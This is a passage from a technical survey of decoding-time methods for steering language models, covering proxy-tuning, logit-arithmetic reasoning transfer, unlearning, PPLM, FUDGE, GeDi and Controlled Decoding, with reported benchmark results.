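| Subtracting the 8B model from before DPO | 5.90 | 19.27 | 3.70 |

Subtracting a smaller model's logits had little consistent effect, while subtracting those of the model's own earlier version raised the score on all three datasets. The results suggest that the choice of model to subtract matters more than subtraction itself, although this was a narrow test of contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues designed for open-ended text.

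### A small pair steering a large model

Tuning a large model is expensive, so several groups have tuned a small one and transferred the difference. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning. Both use

p(token) = softmax(z_large + z_small,tuned − z_small,untuned)

which is the DExperts formula at α = 1. In terms of rewards, the small pair supplies the reward and the large model takes over as the reference. For whole texts, this combination is well founded. For single tokens, there is a mismatch, because the small pair's V depends on how the small model would continue. It may steer the large model away from a step in a proof that only the large model could finish.

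Liu, Han and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 2 70B using the difference between the logits of the tuned and untuned 7B versions. On average across five measures, this closed 88% of the gap to the 70B model that Meta had tuned directly, but the results varied by measure.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B steered by the 7B pair | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
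| School mathematics (accuracy) | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading questions, open answers (true and informative) | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (accuracy) | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |

Steering closed only about half the gap in mathematics. The average is high in large part because of instruction following and toxicity, where the tuned 7B model was already close to the tuned 70B one. Part of the gap also arose because the untuned model, which received no worked examples in its prompts, often failed to address the question.

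Code was a harder case. With a 7B model specialised in Python as the expert, the steered 70B model solved 70.7% of one set of problems, against 68.9% for the expert alone. On a second set, it solved 50.6%, against the expert's 53.6%. Liu, Han and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. Contrastive decoding uses the same difference. It represents what general training at a larger scale adds, which may be little for a model that already specialises in code.

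Mitchell and colleagues used the same formula to study what each stage of training contributes. They combined small and large models from three families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Steering a large untuned model with a small pair, one tuned and one untuned, captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. Steering a small untuned model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error, although the researchers thought GPT-4 was right in most of the disagreements they examined.

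Truncation, which limits the reweighting to likely tokens, mattered less here than in DExperts. The steered Llama 2 model made 0.300 factual errors per prompt without truncation and between 0.289 and 0.352 with it, depending on the cutoff. One likely reason is that α is 1, so the formula doesn't raise extreme ratios to a higher power.

### Transferring reasoning

Newer work uses pairs of small models to make a larger model reason at length, including checking and correcting earlier steps. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't normally reason this way, with a 1.5B reasoning model and its untuned version. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, with eight answers sampled per problem, average accuracy rose from 35.0% to 42.5%. The small reasoning model alone scored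 33.1%. A 32B model trained directly for long reasoning reached 60.2%, so the small pair closed about 30% of the gap.

The gains were much smaller when the large model could already reason well. Zhang and colleagues steered that same 32B reasoning model with a 1.5B pair whose difference came from further reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on one year of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 35.0% to 37.9% on another. Each year has 30 problems and the model attempted each one eight times, so it gave four and seven more correct answers out of 240, which could be due to chance. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so these results don't show whether a small pair can improve the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

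The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training.

### Unlearning

Another use is unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private records or copyrighted text. The ideal correction is the difference between a large model trained without the data and the existing one, but training the clean model is what developers want to avoid. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, estimate the correction with two small models, one trained on the unwanted data and one not:

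p(token) = softmax(z_large + α(z_clean − z_exposed))

*UCD* (2025) shows that if the small pair's difference is always m times the large pair's, setting α = 1/m recovers the clean large model exactly. Real pairs won't meet this condition exactly, so the method depends on how well small models reproduce the large model's pattern of differences.

Merchant and Levy used auxiliary models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. Their method clearly beat earlier ones on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. On MUSE's news articles, it was only slightly better at removing knowledge. It was worse than the best alternatives at preventing word-for-word copying, which simple filters do well. The best α was about 1.5 on both benchmarks. Steering alone leaves the unwanted information in the large model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the correction can still retrieve it. After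 Merchant and Levy trained the large model to imitate its own steered output, it kept most of the benefit without the auxiliary models.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ULD, which trains a single assistant model to retain the unwanted data and forget everything else, then subtracts its logits. According to *SoK* (2025), the assistant's logits are low or nearly uniform on ordinary text, so subtracting them has little effect there. ULD therefore avoids a problem that DExperts has when it uses only an anti-expert, which is that the subtraction also penalises harmless features of style. EASE, a method in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), uses two assistants instead, one for deletion and one for compensation, each with its own weight.

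### When the vocabularies differ

Like DExperts, all these methods need models that share a vocabulary, and models from different developers usually don't. One model may have "thanked" as a single token while another splits it into "thank" and "ed", so the second model has no logit for "thanked" to add.

When models have different vocabularies, one remedy is to match tokens by spelling. Zhang and colleagues paired each token with the one in the other vocabulary that differed by the fewest character edits. With this matching, their Qwen pair improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models on a mathematics test by up to 25.9 percentage points. Merchant and Levy looked first for exact matches and then for shared beginnings, and found that auxiliary models from other families did almost as well as those from the same family. Matching by spelling is approximate, since unrelated words can have similar spellings.

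*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the requirement by converting every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. A byte is a unit of stored text with 256 possible values, and a plain English letter takes up one byte. In the letter example, ignoring the space before the word, the next byte is "t" with probability 0.547 and "i" with probability 0.453, which is the combined probability of "insulted" and "ignored". If the decoder picks "i", the next byte is "n" with probability 0.331/0.453, or 0.73, and "g" with probability 0.27. A real converter must also account for the different ways tokens can spell the same text.

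Once every model predicts bytes, the decoder can add and subtract their log-probabilities even if their original vocabularies differ. The paper used this to steer an untuned Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama model and the tuned OLMo model alone.

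## Reweighting tokens by the predicted chance of an attribute

The methods described so far steer text using differences between language models. FUDGE and GeDi instead use Bayes' rule to weight each token by a prediction about the finished text. PPLM, an earlier method, started from the same rule.

### Bayes' rule for one token

Bayes' rule defined the target distribution for whole texts. For a single token, it gives

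p(token given prefix and attribute) = p(token given prefix) × p(attribute given prefix + token) / p(attribute given prefix)

The base model supplies the first factor. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute once the token is in place. A decoder that only bans bad tokens ignores this chance, which is why it can run into dead ends. The denominator is the same chance before the token is chosen. It doesn't depend on the token, so it drops out when the decoder rescales the probabilities:

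p(token given prefix and attribute) ∝ p(token given prefix) × p(attribute given prefix + token)

An attribute predictor is a model that estimates the second factor. Suppose the attribute is positive sentiment and the text so far is "She read the letter and". The predictor might put the chance of a positive text at 0.9 if the next word is "thanked", 0.2 if it is "insulted" and 0.6 if it is "ignored".

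| Token | Base probability | Predicted chance | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 0.547 | 0.9 | 0.492 | 0.779 |
| insulted | 0.331 | 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.105 |
| ignored | 0.122 | 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.116 |

The products add up to 0.631, which is the chance of a positive text before the model chooses the next token. "Thanked" becomes more likely because 0.9 is above that figure, and the other two become less likely because 0.2 and 0.6 are below it. "Insulted" keeps about a tenth of the probability because a fifth of the texts that continue that way still turn out positive.

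If the predictions were exact, a decoder that applied this rule at every step would sample from the base model's distribution conditioned on the attribute, without discarding any drafts. Each step multiplies the base probability by p(attribute given prefix + token) and divides it by p(attribute given prefix). Over a whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves p(attribute given text) / p(attribute), as in the formula for whole texts.

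If a predictor doubles every token's chance, the result doesn't change, because the factor of two disappears in rescaling. Errors that differ between tokens do change the result, and when the attribute is rare, even tiny errors can have a large effect. If two tokens each have a true chance of 0.001 and the predictor gives 0.001 for one and 0.003 for the other, the decoder wrongly triples the odds of the second relative to the first.

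### PPLM: changing activations by gradient

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) wanted to combine any language model with any small attribute model. They used two kinds of attribute model with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. For topics, they wrote a list of words and scored the total probability that the next token would be one of them. For sentiment, they trained a single-layer classifier on GPT-2's internal representation of the text, with about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

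PPLM changes the model's activations instead of multiplying probabilities. When GPT-2 computes a new token, it uses stored activations from earlier tokens. PPLM calculates the gradient of the attribute score with respect to these activations, which shows how to change them to raise the score. It moves them a small step in that direction, usually three to ten times, then recomputes the logits and samples a token.

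Following this gradient alone soon produces nonsense that scores well. To guard against this, PPLM penalizes the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions, and samples from a blend of the two distributions, proportional to p_altered^γ × p_original^(1−γ), with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. Dathathri and colleagues could also generate several texts, drop the repetitive ones and keep the one that the attribute model scored highest.

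Human annotators judged whether the texts had the requested topic or sentiment, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Setup | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency in the sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one text | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM, one text | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For sentiment, choosing the best of several ordinary texts worked as well as changing the activations, and it didn't reduce fluency. For topics, it barely helped, probably because GPT-2 writes about a given topic unprompted less often than it expresses a given sentiment, so there may be no on-topic text to choose.

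PPLM also reduced toxicity in some cases. With prompts that other researchers had used software to optimise for provoking racist output, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The results were less clear for three prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

As a baseline, Dathathri and colleagues directly raised the output probabilities of the listed topic words. Annotators judged 35.7% of the resulting texts to be on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM. The researchers took this as further evidence that changing activations works better than reweighting outputs. But their baseline considered only the next token, so they didn't test reweighting based on a prediction about the finished text.

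### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

*FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a predictor that reads an unfinished text and estimates whether the finished text will have a given attribute.

The predictor was trained on texts with known labels. Each text was cut off after every token, and every prefix was given the label of the full text. Suppose two training texts begin "She read the letter and insulted him", but one ends with a wedding and is labeled positive, while the other ends with a slammed door and is labeled negative. The predictor can't match both labels for the shared opening, so training pushes its output towards the share of positive texts among those with that opening. This share is an estimate of p(attribute given prefix). An ordinary sentiment classifier, trained only on complete texts, would score the opening as if the story ended there.

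The share depends on which texts the predictor learns from. For two of their three tests, Yang and Klein trained the predictor on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, the model they then steered. The predictor therefore learned how that model tends to continue a prefix. A predictor trained on human writing would learn how people continue it, which may be different.

At each step, FUDGE works as follows:

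1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the decoder keeps the 200 most likely tokens.
2. The decoder appends each of these tokens to the prefix, and the predictor scores the 200 resulting prefixes.
3. The decoder multiplies each token's base probability by its predicted chance, rescales the products and chooses a token.

The predictor has to be small because it scores 200 prefixes for every token generated. Yang and Klein mostly used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that needs less computation than GPT-2. FUDGE needs the base model's output probabilities but not its activations or gradients, and it ran many times faster than PPLM.

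Limiting the candidates to 200 had little effect on control. In the topic test described below, the main success score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

### Couplets, topics and translations

The hardest of the three tests was completing a rhyming couplet. Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line that had ten syllables in iambic metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE used separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. A program checked the results.

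| Method | Success | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |

One couplet shows the benefit of predicting ahead. After a line ending in "I fear", FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." It could have written "clear" straight after "That's", but adding "pretty" put the rhyme on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth. The predictors made this possible even though their training texts contained almost no correct couplets.

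If the predictions had been exact, the success rate would have been close to 100%, because the decoder would never have chosen a token that made a valid line impossible. Most of the failures involved the rhyme or ending the sentence on the tenth syllable. Success was sometimes impossible because Shakespeare's line ended in a word missing from the checker's pronouncing dictionary. The checker was strict and passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own second lines.

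PPLM failed completely because its predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor. They took GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, whereas FUDGE's predictors take the text itself. Yang and Klein suspect that information about sound is hard to extract from the hidden layer.

A decoder could have scored 100% by banning every word that broke the metre or rhyme. This method works when a program can check a rule word by word, but no such rule determines whether text is on a topic.

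In the topic test, which used PPLM's seven topics and 20 opening phrases, the predictor estimated whether a given word from the topic's list would appear later in the text. If Yang and Klein had counted the listed words, a text could have scored well just by repeating them, so they counted related words that were not on the list. FUDGE's texts contained 0.59 such words on average, compared with 0.48 for PPLM and 0.22 for unsteered GPT-2. The difference between FUDGE and PPLM was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

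Human ratings showed a larger gap. Three crowd workers compared each of 420 pairs of texts.

| Method compared with FUDGE | On topic: that method | On topic: FUDGE | Fluency: that method | Fluency: FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM, one text | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

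The fixed bonus often made GPT-2 repeat the listed words, while FUDGE could instead favor words that led up to them. In a text about space, FUDGE introduced "a mysterious ship", which then landed on Earth. "Earth" was on the list, but "ship" wasn't. Both methods reweight outputs, so the weak results of earlier reweighting methods came at least partly from considering only the next token.

The third test was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches reference translations. The references were tidied versions of the original English translations, so making the output more formal could also raise its BLEU score.

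| Method | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| Translation, then rewriting by a style model | 7.87 | 0.96 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |

Rewriting made almost everything formal but often lost the meaning, while FUDGE kept the meaning but controlled formality only weakly. With a translation model fine-tuned on the conversations, FUDGE raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48 and left BLEU almost unchanged. Many of its changes affected only punctuation or capital letters. The formality predictor was trained on writing about entertainment and music, so its predictions may have been poor for transcribed speech.

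One way to strengthen control is to raise the predicted chances to a power greater than 1. Yang and Klein did not do this in the couplet and translation tests because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. In the topic test, however, they used a strength setting, roughly the number of listed words that should appear. Raising it from 2 to 8 increased the success score from 0.49 to 0.76, but it also increased perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5.

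### GeDi: scoring the whole vocabulary at once

FUDGE's predictor has to read every candidate separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *GeDi* by using a small language model as the predictor. They trained it on texts with a label in front of each, so that it learned to write, for example, positive or negative text on request. Such a model is called class-conditional.

At each step, GeDi runs this model on the prefix twice, once with the desired label and once with the opposite one. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For any candidate token, let P⁺ be the probability of the text so far, including the candidate, under the desired label, and let P⁻ be its probability under the opposite label. If both labels are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

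p(attribute given prefix + token) = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

FUDGE's predictor estimates the same quantity, but GeDi computes it for the whole vocabulary by running the small model twice. Krause and colleagues reported that GeDi was more than 30 times as fast as PPLM.

The formula needs adjusting for longer texts because small differences between the two labels build up. If each of the first 50 tokens is 1.2 times as likely under the positive label as under the negative one, the odds that the text is positive are 1.2^50, or about 9,100 to 1. With the expert and anti-expert from the DExperts example as the positive and negative versions of the model, "thanked" is 3.14 times as likely under the positive version as under the negative one, and "insulted" is only 0.156 times as likely. The text's chance of being positive is then 0.99997 if the next token is "thanked" and 0.9993 if it is "insulted". These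 chances are so close that reweighting by them barely steers the text.

GeDi therefore divides the log-probability of the text by its length, which turns the accumulated evidence into an average per token. In the example, and leaving out a scale factor that GeDi learns in training, the two chances become 0.550 and 0.536. The score no longer saturates, but the gap is still small, because one token contributes only 1/51 of the average. An exponent, ω, widens it:

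p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × p(attribute given prefix + token)^ω

Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. At that setting, the small gap multiplies the odds of "thanked" against "insulted" by about 2.2. Without length normalisation, ω = 30 would change those odds by only 2%.

GeDi then filters out the tokens with the lowest chances of the attribute. With the recommended settings, it ranks the tokens by that chance and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens that together hold at least 20% of the reweighted probability. It also keeps any other token whose chance is above 0.8. This can remove most of the candidates. If FUDGE's predictions of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 went through the filter, only "thanked" (0.9) would remain. The DExperts filter instead depends only on the base model's probabilities.

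Training also has two aims. A class-conditional model normally learns only to predict text from its label, which doesn't necessarily make it good at telling the labels apart. Krause and colleagues therefore minimised

λ × (loss for predicting the text) + (1 − λ) × (loss for classifying the text by Bayes' rule)

where λ = 1 is ordinary language-model training. Yang and Klein acknowledged GeDi's strong performance but pointed out that it relies on several heuristics. Length normalisation, a large exponent and the filter all take its output away from the distribution that Bayes' rule defines.

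### GeDi's tests on sentiment and toxicity

In the sentiment test, Krause and colleagues trained the class-conditional model on film reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 XL as it continued passages from books. Human raters judged the continuations on tone, fluency and resemblance to a book, and found that the steered text followed the requested tone and still read like a book. Text generated directly from the class-conditional model often drifted into film reviews. Steering largely avoids this because words typical of reviews are about equally likely under both labels, so their probabilities mostly cancel out when the method compares the labels, as they do in DExperts.

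The toxicity test used prompts that tended to make GPT-2 XL produce toxic text. Raters scored toxicity from 1 to 3 and linguistic quality from 1 to 4. GeDi's output averaged 1.17 for toxicity and 3.44 for quality with λ = 0.6, and 1.13 and 3.25 with λ = 1. GeDi made GPT-2 XL significantly less toxic without lowering the quality of its text. The classification loss did not reduce toxicity further, and its main benefit seems to have been better-written text.

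GeDi's topic labels were ordinary words, and after training on four topics it could also steer text towards a new topic when given a keyword for that topic as the label.

### How GeDi differs from DExperts

GeDi and DExperts can use the same pair of models, but they turn the two probabilities into different factors. Let r be the ratio of a token's probability under the desired model to its probability under the undesired one. DExperts multiplies the base probability by r^α. GeDi, without length normalisation and with ω = 1, multiplies it by

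O × r / (1 + O × r)

where O is the odds that the prefix already belongs to the desired class. If the odds are even, O is 1 and the factor is r / (1 + r).

When r is small, r / (1 + r) is close to r, so both methods penalise a bad token about equally. When r is large, GeDi's factor levels off just below 1, while the DExperts factor keeps growing. For example, a token with r = 100 gets ten times the factor of a token with r = 10 under DExperts at α = 1, but only 1.09 times under GeDi. GeDi is therefore much better at suppressing bad tokens than at distinguishing good ones from very good ones.

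The table applies both rules to the letter example, with α = 1 and ω = 1.

| Token | r | GeDi factor, even odds | DExperts result | GeDi, even odds | GeDi, prefix 90% positive | GeDi, prefix 10% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 3.14 | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.790 | 0.634 | 0.879 |
| insulted | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.233 | 0.035 |
| ignored | 1.15 | 0.536 | 0.074 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.086 |

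DExperts applies the same formula however positive the text is, but GeDi steers less when the prefix already looks positive, as the last two columns show. In that case, "insulted" keeps a probability of 0.233, not far below its original 0.331. When the prefix looks negative, O × r is small for every token, and GeDi's result approaches that of DExperts.

Relaxing in this way is right if the estimate for the prefix is right, because a text that is almost certain to be positive can contain one insult and still be positive. If the estimate is too confident, GeDi stops steering too soon. The cap also means that a large ω magnifies the penalties on bad tokens far more than it magnifies slight preferences among good ones.

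Liu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that combining models' probabilities directly, as DExperts does, steers better than using them to estimate class probabilities, as GeDi does. In their sentiment test, DExperts made 94% of continuations positive after neutral prompts and 36% after negative ones, compared with 86% and 27% for GeDi. DExperts also had lower perplexity (46 against 58) and did better on toxicity.

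These results don't isolate the effect of the formula. GeDi ran with ω = 30, its own filter and a penalty for repeated words, any of which could have hurt fluency. Its class-conditional model was a GPT-2 Medium trained on different film reviews, but neither the model's size nor the reviews explain the gap. DExperts still reached 95% and 32% with auxiliary models smaller than GeDi's, and GeDi did slightly worse when retrained on the reviews used for DExperts. When people rated attempts to turn positive prompts negative, GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and relevant.

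### Simpler Japanese for beginners

More recently, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used FUDGE to control how difficult a chatbot's language is. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, they built a conversation partner for students of Japanese from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model about 600 times the size of the smallest GPT-2. For the predictor, they trained ModernBERT, a small text-reading model, on sentences from Japanese web pages, each labelled with one of five levels from a standard proficiency test. As in the original FUDGE, they gave every prefix the label of its full sentence.

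The decoder scored the 50 most likely tokens but did not multiply probabilities by Bayes' rule. It mixed the two models' logits:

combined logit = λ × predictor's logit for the target level + (1 − λ) × base logit

The difference matters at λ = 0.8, the setting Jin and colleagues used with students. The formula then multiplies the base logits by 0.2, which is equivalent to raising the temperature to 5. In the letter example, this alone would flatten the base probabilities from 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122 to 0.378, 0.342 and 0.280. The scaling removes much of the base model's preference among the 50 candidates, so the cutoff is needed to exclude nonsensical tokens. Jin and colleagues suspect that the cutoff kept the text fluent. Fluency fell sharply above λ = 0.9.

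Six university students, most of them beginners, each held a six-turn spoken conversation with four versions of the chatbot. After each turn, they marked the words they didn't know and reported whether they had understood the overall meaning.

| Version | Turns understood | Unknown words | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt with examples | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
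| Easiest of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

With prompts alone, the chatbot's language became harder as the conversation went on, even when the prompt described the student's level in detail and listed 100 familiar expressions. FUDGE kept the difficulty fairly constant, probably because its predictor acts on every token, while a prompt's influence can fade as the conversation gets longer.

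The study had only 36 responses per method, and responses from the same student aren't independent. The advantage was also much smaller in simulated conversations between two models. Measured with word lists, 13.3% of words in those conversations were above the target level with FUDGE at λ = 0.8, compared with 14.4% for the same model with the detailed prompt. Models newer than Qwen2.5 may also follow instructions about difficulty more consistently.

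## From attribute prediction to expected reward over future text

FUDGE and GeDi both depend on one number, the chance that a text will have the attribute once a candidate token is in place. For a given base model, this number has an exact definition:

p(attribute given prefix) = sum over all continuations of p(continuation given prefix) × p(attribute given finished text)

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the term "expected attribute probability" for the attribute's probability averaged over the base model's own continuations.

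A predictor trained on text that the base model didn't write estimates a different average. Suppose 20% of GPT-2's continuations of "She read the letter and insulted" end happily, while half of published novelists' continuations do. A predictor trained on novels would learn 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the FUDGE rule would then give "insulted" a probability of 0.226 instead of 0.105, even though GPT-2 seldom writes a happy ending after that opening.

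### Judging only the present

Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin a text with token A or token B, and that 10% of the continuations after A have the attribute, as do 90% of those after B. Half of all the model's texts then have the attribute, and a tenth of those begin with A. Exact conditioning on the attribute therefore picks A as the first token 10% of the time.

A decoder that bans tokens only when they break a rule still picks A half the time, and then forces one of the rare good endings.

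| Text | Base model | Exact conditioning | Judging only the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the attribute | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A, without it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with the attribute | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B, without it | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods always produce the attribute. Exact conditioning doubles the probability of every good text, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The other decoder multiplies the probability of good texts that begin with A by ten and of those that begin with B by only 1.1, so its output contains far too many texts that are unlikely under the base model.

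### From a yes-or-no attribute to a reward

Many goals, such as helpfulness, are a matter of degree, so developers score finished texts with a reward r. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best distribution over whole texts is proportional to p_base(text) × exp(r/β), as in the derivation for tuned models. A decoder picks one token at a time, so it needs the next-token probabilities of this distribution.

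To get it, add up the probabilities of all texts that start with a given prefix. The total is proportional to the base probability of the prefix times W(prefix), the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. Dividing the total for the prefix plus a token by the total for the prefix alone gives

p(token) = p_base(token) × W(prefix + token) / W(prefix)

The value function V from that derivation equals β log W, so the rule is also

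p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × exp(V(prefix + token)/β)

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result by working backwards from the last token. If V is known, the base model does not have to be trained further.

FUDGE corresponds to a yes-or-no reward. If we replace exp(r/β) with 1 for a finished text that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, W is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats both cases as one problem.

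A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives a softer version of exact conditioning. If q is the chance of success, W = 1 + q(exp(1/β) − 1). In the example, A has a probability of 31.5% at β = 1 and almost exactly 10% at β = 0.1, as under exact conditioning.

### Controlled Decoding

In practice, a trained model has to estimate the value of a prefix. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls this model a prefix scorer. It predicts the average reward of the base model's continuations of that prefix.

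"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE replaces FUDGE's attribute labels with rewards. The base model writes a text, a reward model scores it, and the scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix of the text. CD-Q relies on the fact that a prefix's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The scorer computes this average from its own current predictions and learns to match it. It learns from the true reward only at the last token. CD-Q can therefore learn from texts that the base model did not write.

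A decoder can apply the scorer to single tokens or to blocks of tokens. Token-wise control samples each token with probability proportional to p_base(token) × exp(λ × score), where λ is the control strength. Block-wise control draws K candidate blocks of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the block with the highest score, and repeats.

The natural alternative is best-of-K, which draws K whole texts and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is a strong baseline, and *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that it asymptotically optimises the same KL-penalised objective. But the user has to wait for K complete texts, whereas block-wise control can show the first M tokens as soon as it has chosen them.

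Mudgal and colleagues steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and compared each method's gain with its KL divergence from the base model. When the reward was the reply's length, block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-K with K = 50. Token-wise control also beat two methods that retrain the model, DPO and its variant IPO.

Results were weaker for rewards learned from human preferences. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise control improved little on the baselines. Block-wise control improved the replies substantially, but neither version matched best-of-K, and block-wise CD-Q also fell short of it on summaries. The scorers may have limited the results. On a test set of reply pairs, they agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Results improved with block length up to 32 tokens, the longest tested.

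Without retraining, the CD-Q scorer steered two other PaLM 2 models about as well as best-of-K. Exact values would differ between base models because each continues a prefix differently, but these models were apparently similar enough for the scorer to transfer.

Later tests of block-wise control were more favourable. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) gave block-wise selection the same amount of computation as best-of-30, but drew more candidates for the first blocks and fewer for later ones. They tested eight open models on four datasets covering harmlessness, sentiment and school mathematics. In 31 of the 32 combinations, their method had a higher win rate against the unsteered model than best-of-30 did. On mathematics with Mistral-7B, it won 77% of comparisons, against 54% for best-of-30. Drawing more candidates for later blocks worked less well than drawing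 the same number for every block, so early choices seem to matter most. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Mudgal and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence, and Quamar and colleagues compared them at equal computation.

### Expected reward and the exact value

Controlled Decoding uses the average reward in place of the V in the KL-regularised optimum. Its token-wise rule is optimal for a narrower problem, in which the decoder steers only the next token and the base model writes the rest. In practice, the decoder also steers the later tokens, so it can often reach a good ending that the base model would rarely reach alone. V accounts for this by giving high rewards more weight.

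Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two branches. The left branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, 5% of the base model's continuations receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, for an average of 0.05. If the two branches start out equally likely and β is 0.1, Controlled Decoding takes the left branch 62% of the time, and this share rises as β shrinks. The exact rule takes the right branch 99.8% of the time and then steers towards the ending with a reward of 1.

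With a yes-or-no reward, both methods rank tokens in the same order, because both factors rise with the chance of success. But Controlled Decoding, because it uses the average reward, steers too strongly when success is common and too weakly when it is rare. At β = 0.1, the exact rule favours a token with a 90% chance of success over one with a 10% chance by a factor of 9, while Controlled Decoding favours it by a factor of nearly 3,000. For chances of 1% and 0.1%, the exact rule's factor is 9.6 and Controlled Decoding's is 1.09.

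Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They used a 1B Llama model to estimate future reward for larger Llama models.

| Base model and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
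| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but it moved the model less than half as far from its original distribution. We would expect this if Controlled Decoding oversteers when success is common.

The formula may not explain the whole difference, because Q♯ also trains its predictor differently. A predictor trained only on the base model's texts may be inaccurate on the unusual prefixes that steering produces. Q♯ therefore generates the beginning of some training texts with the steered model and the rest with the base model. The predictor estimates the whole distribution of future rewards, so a user can change β without retraining it. The 1B predictor also raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

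### Reward models that score each token

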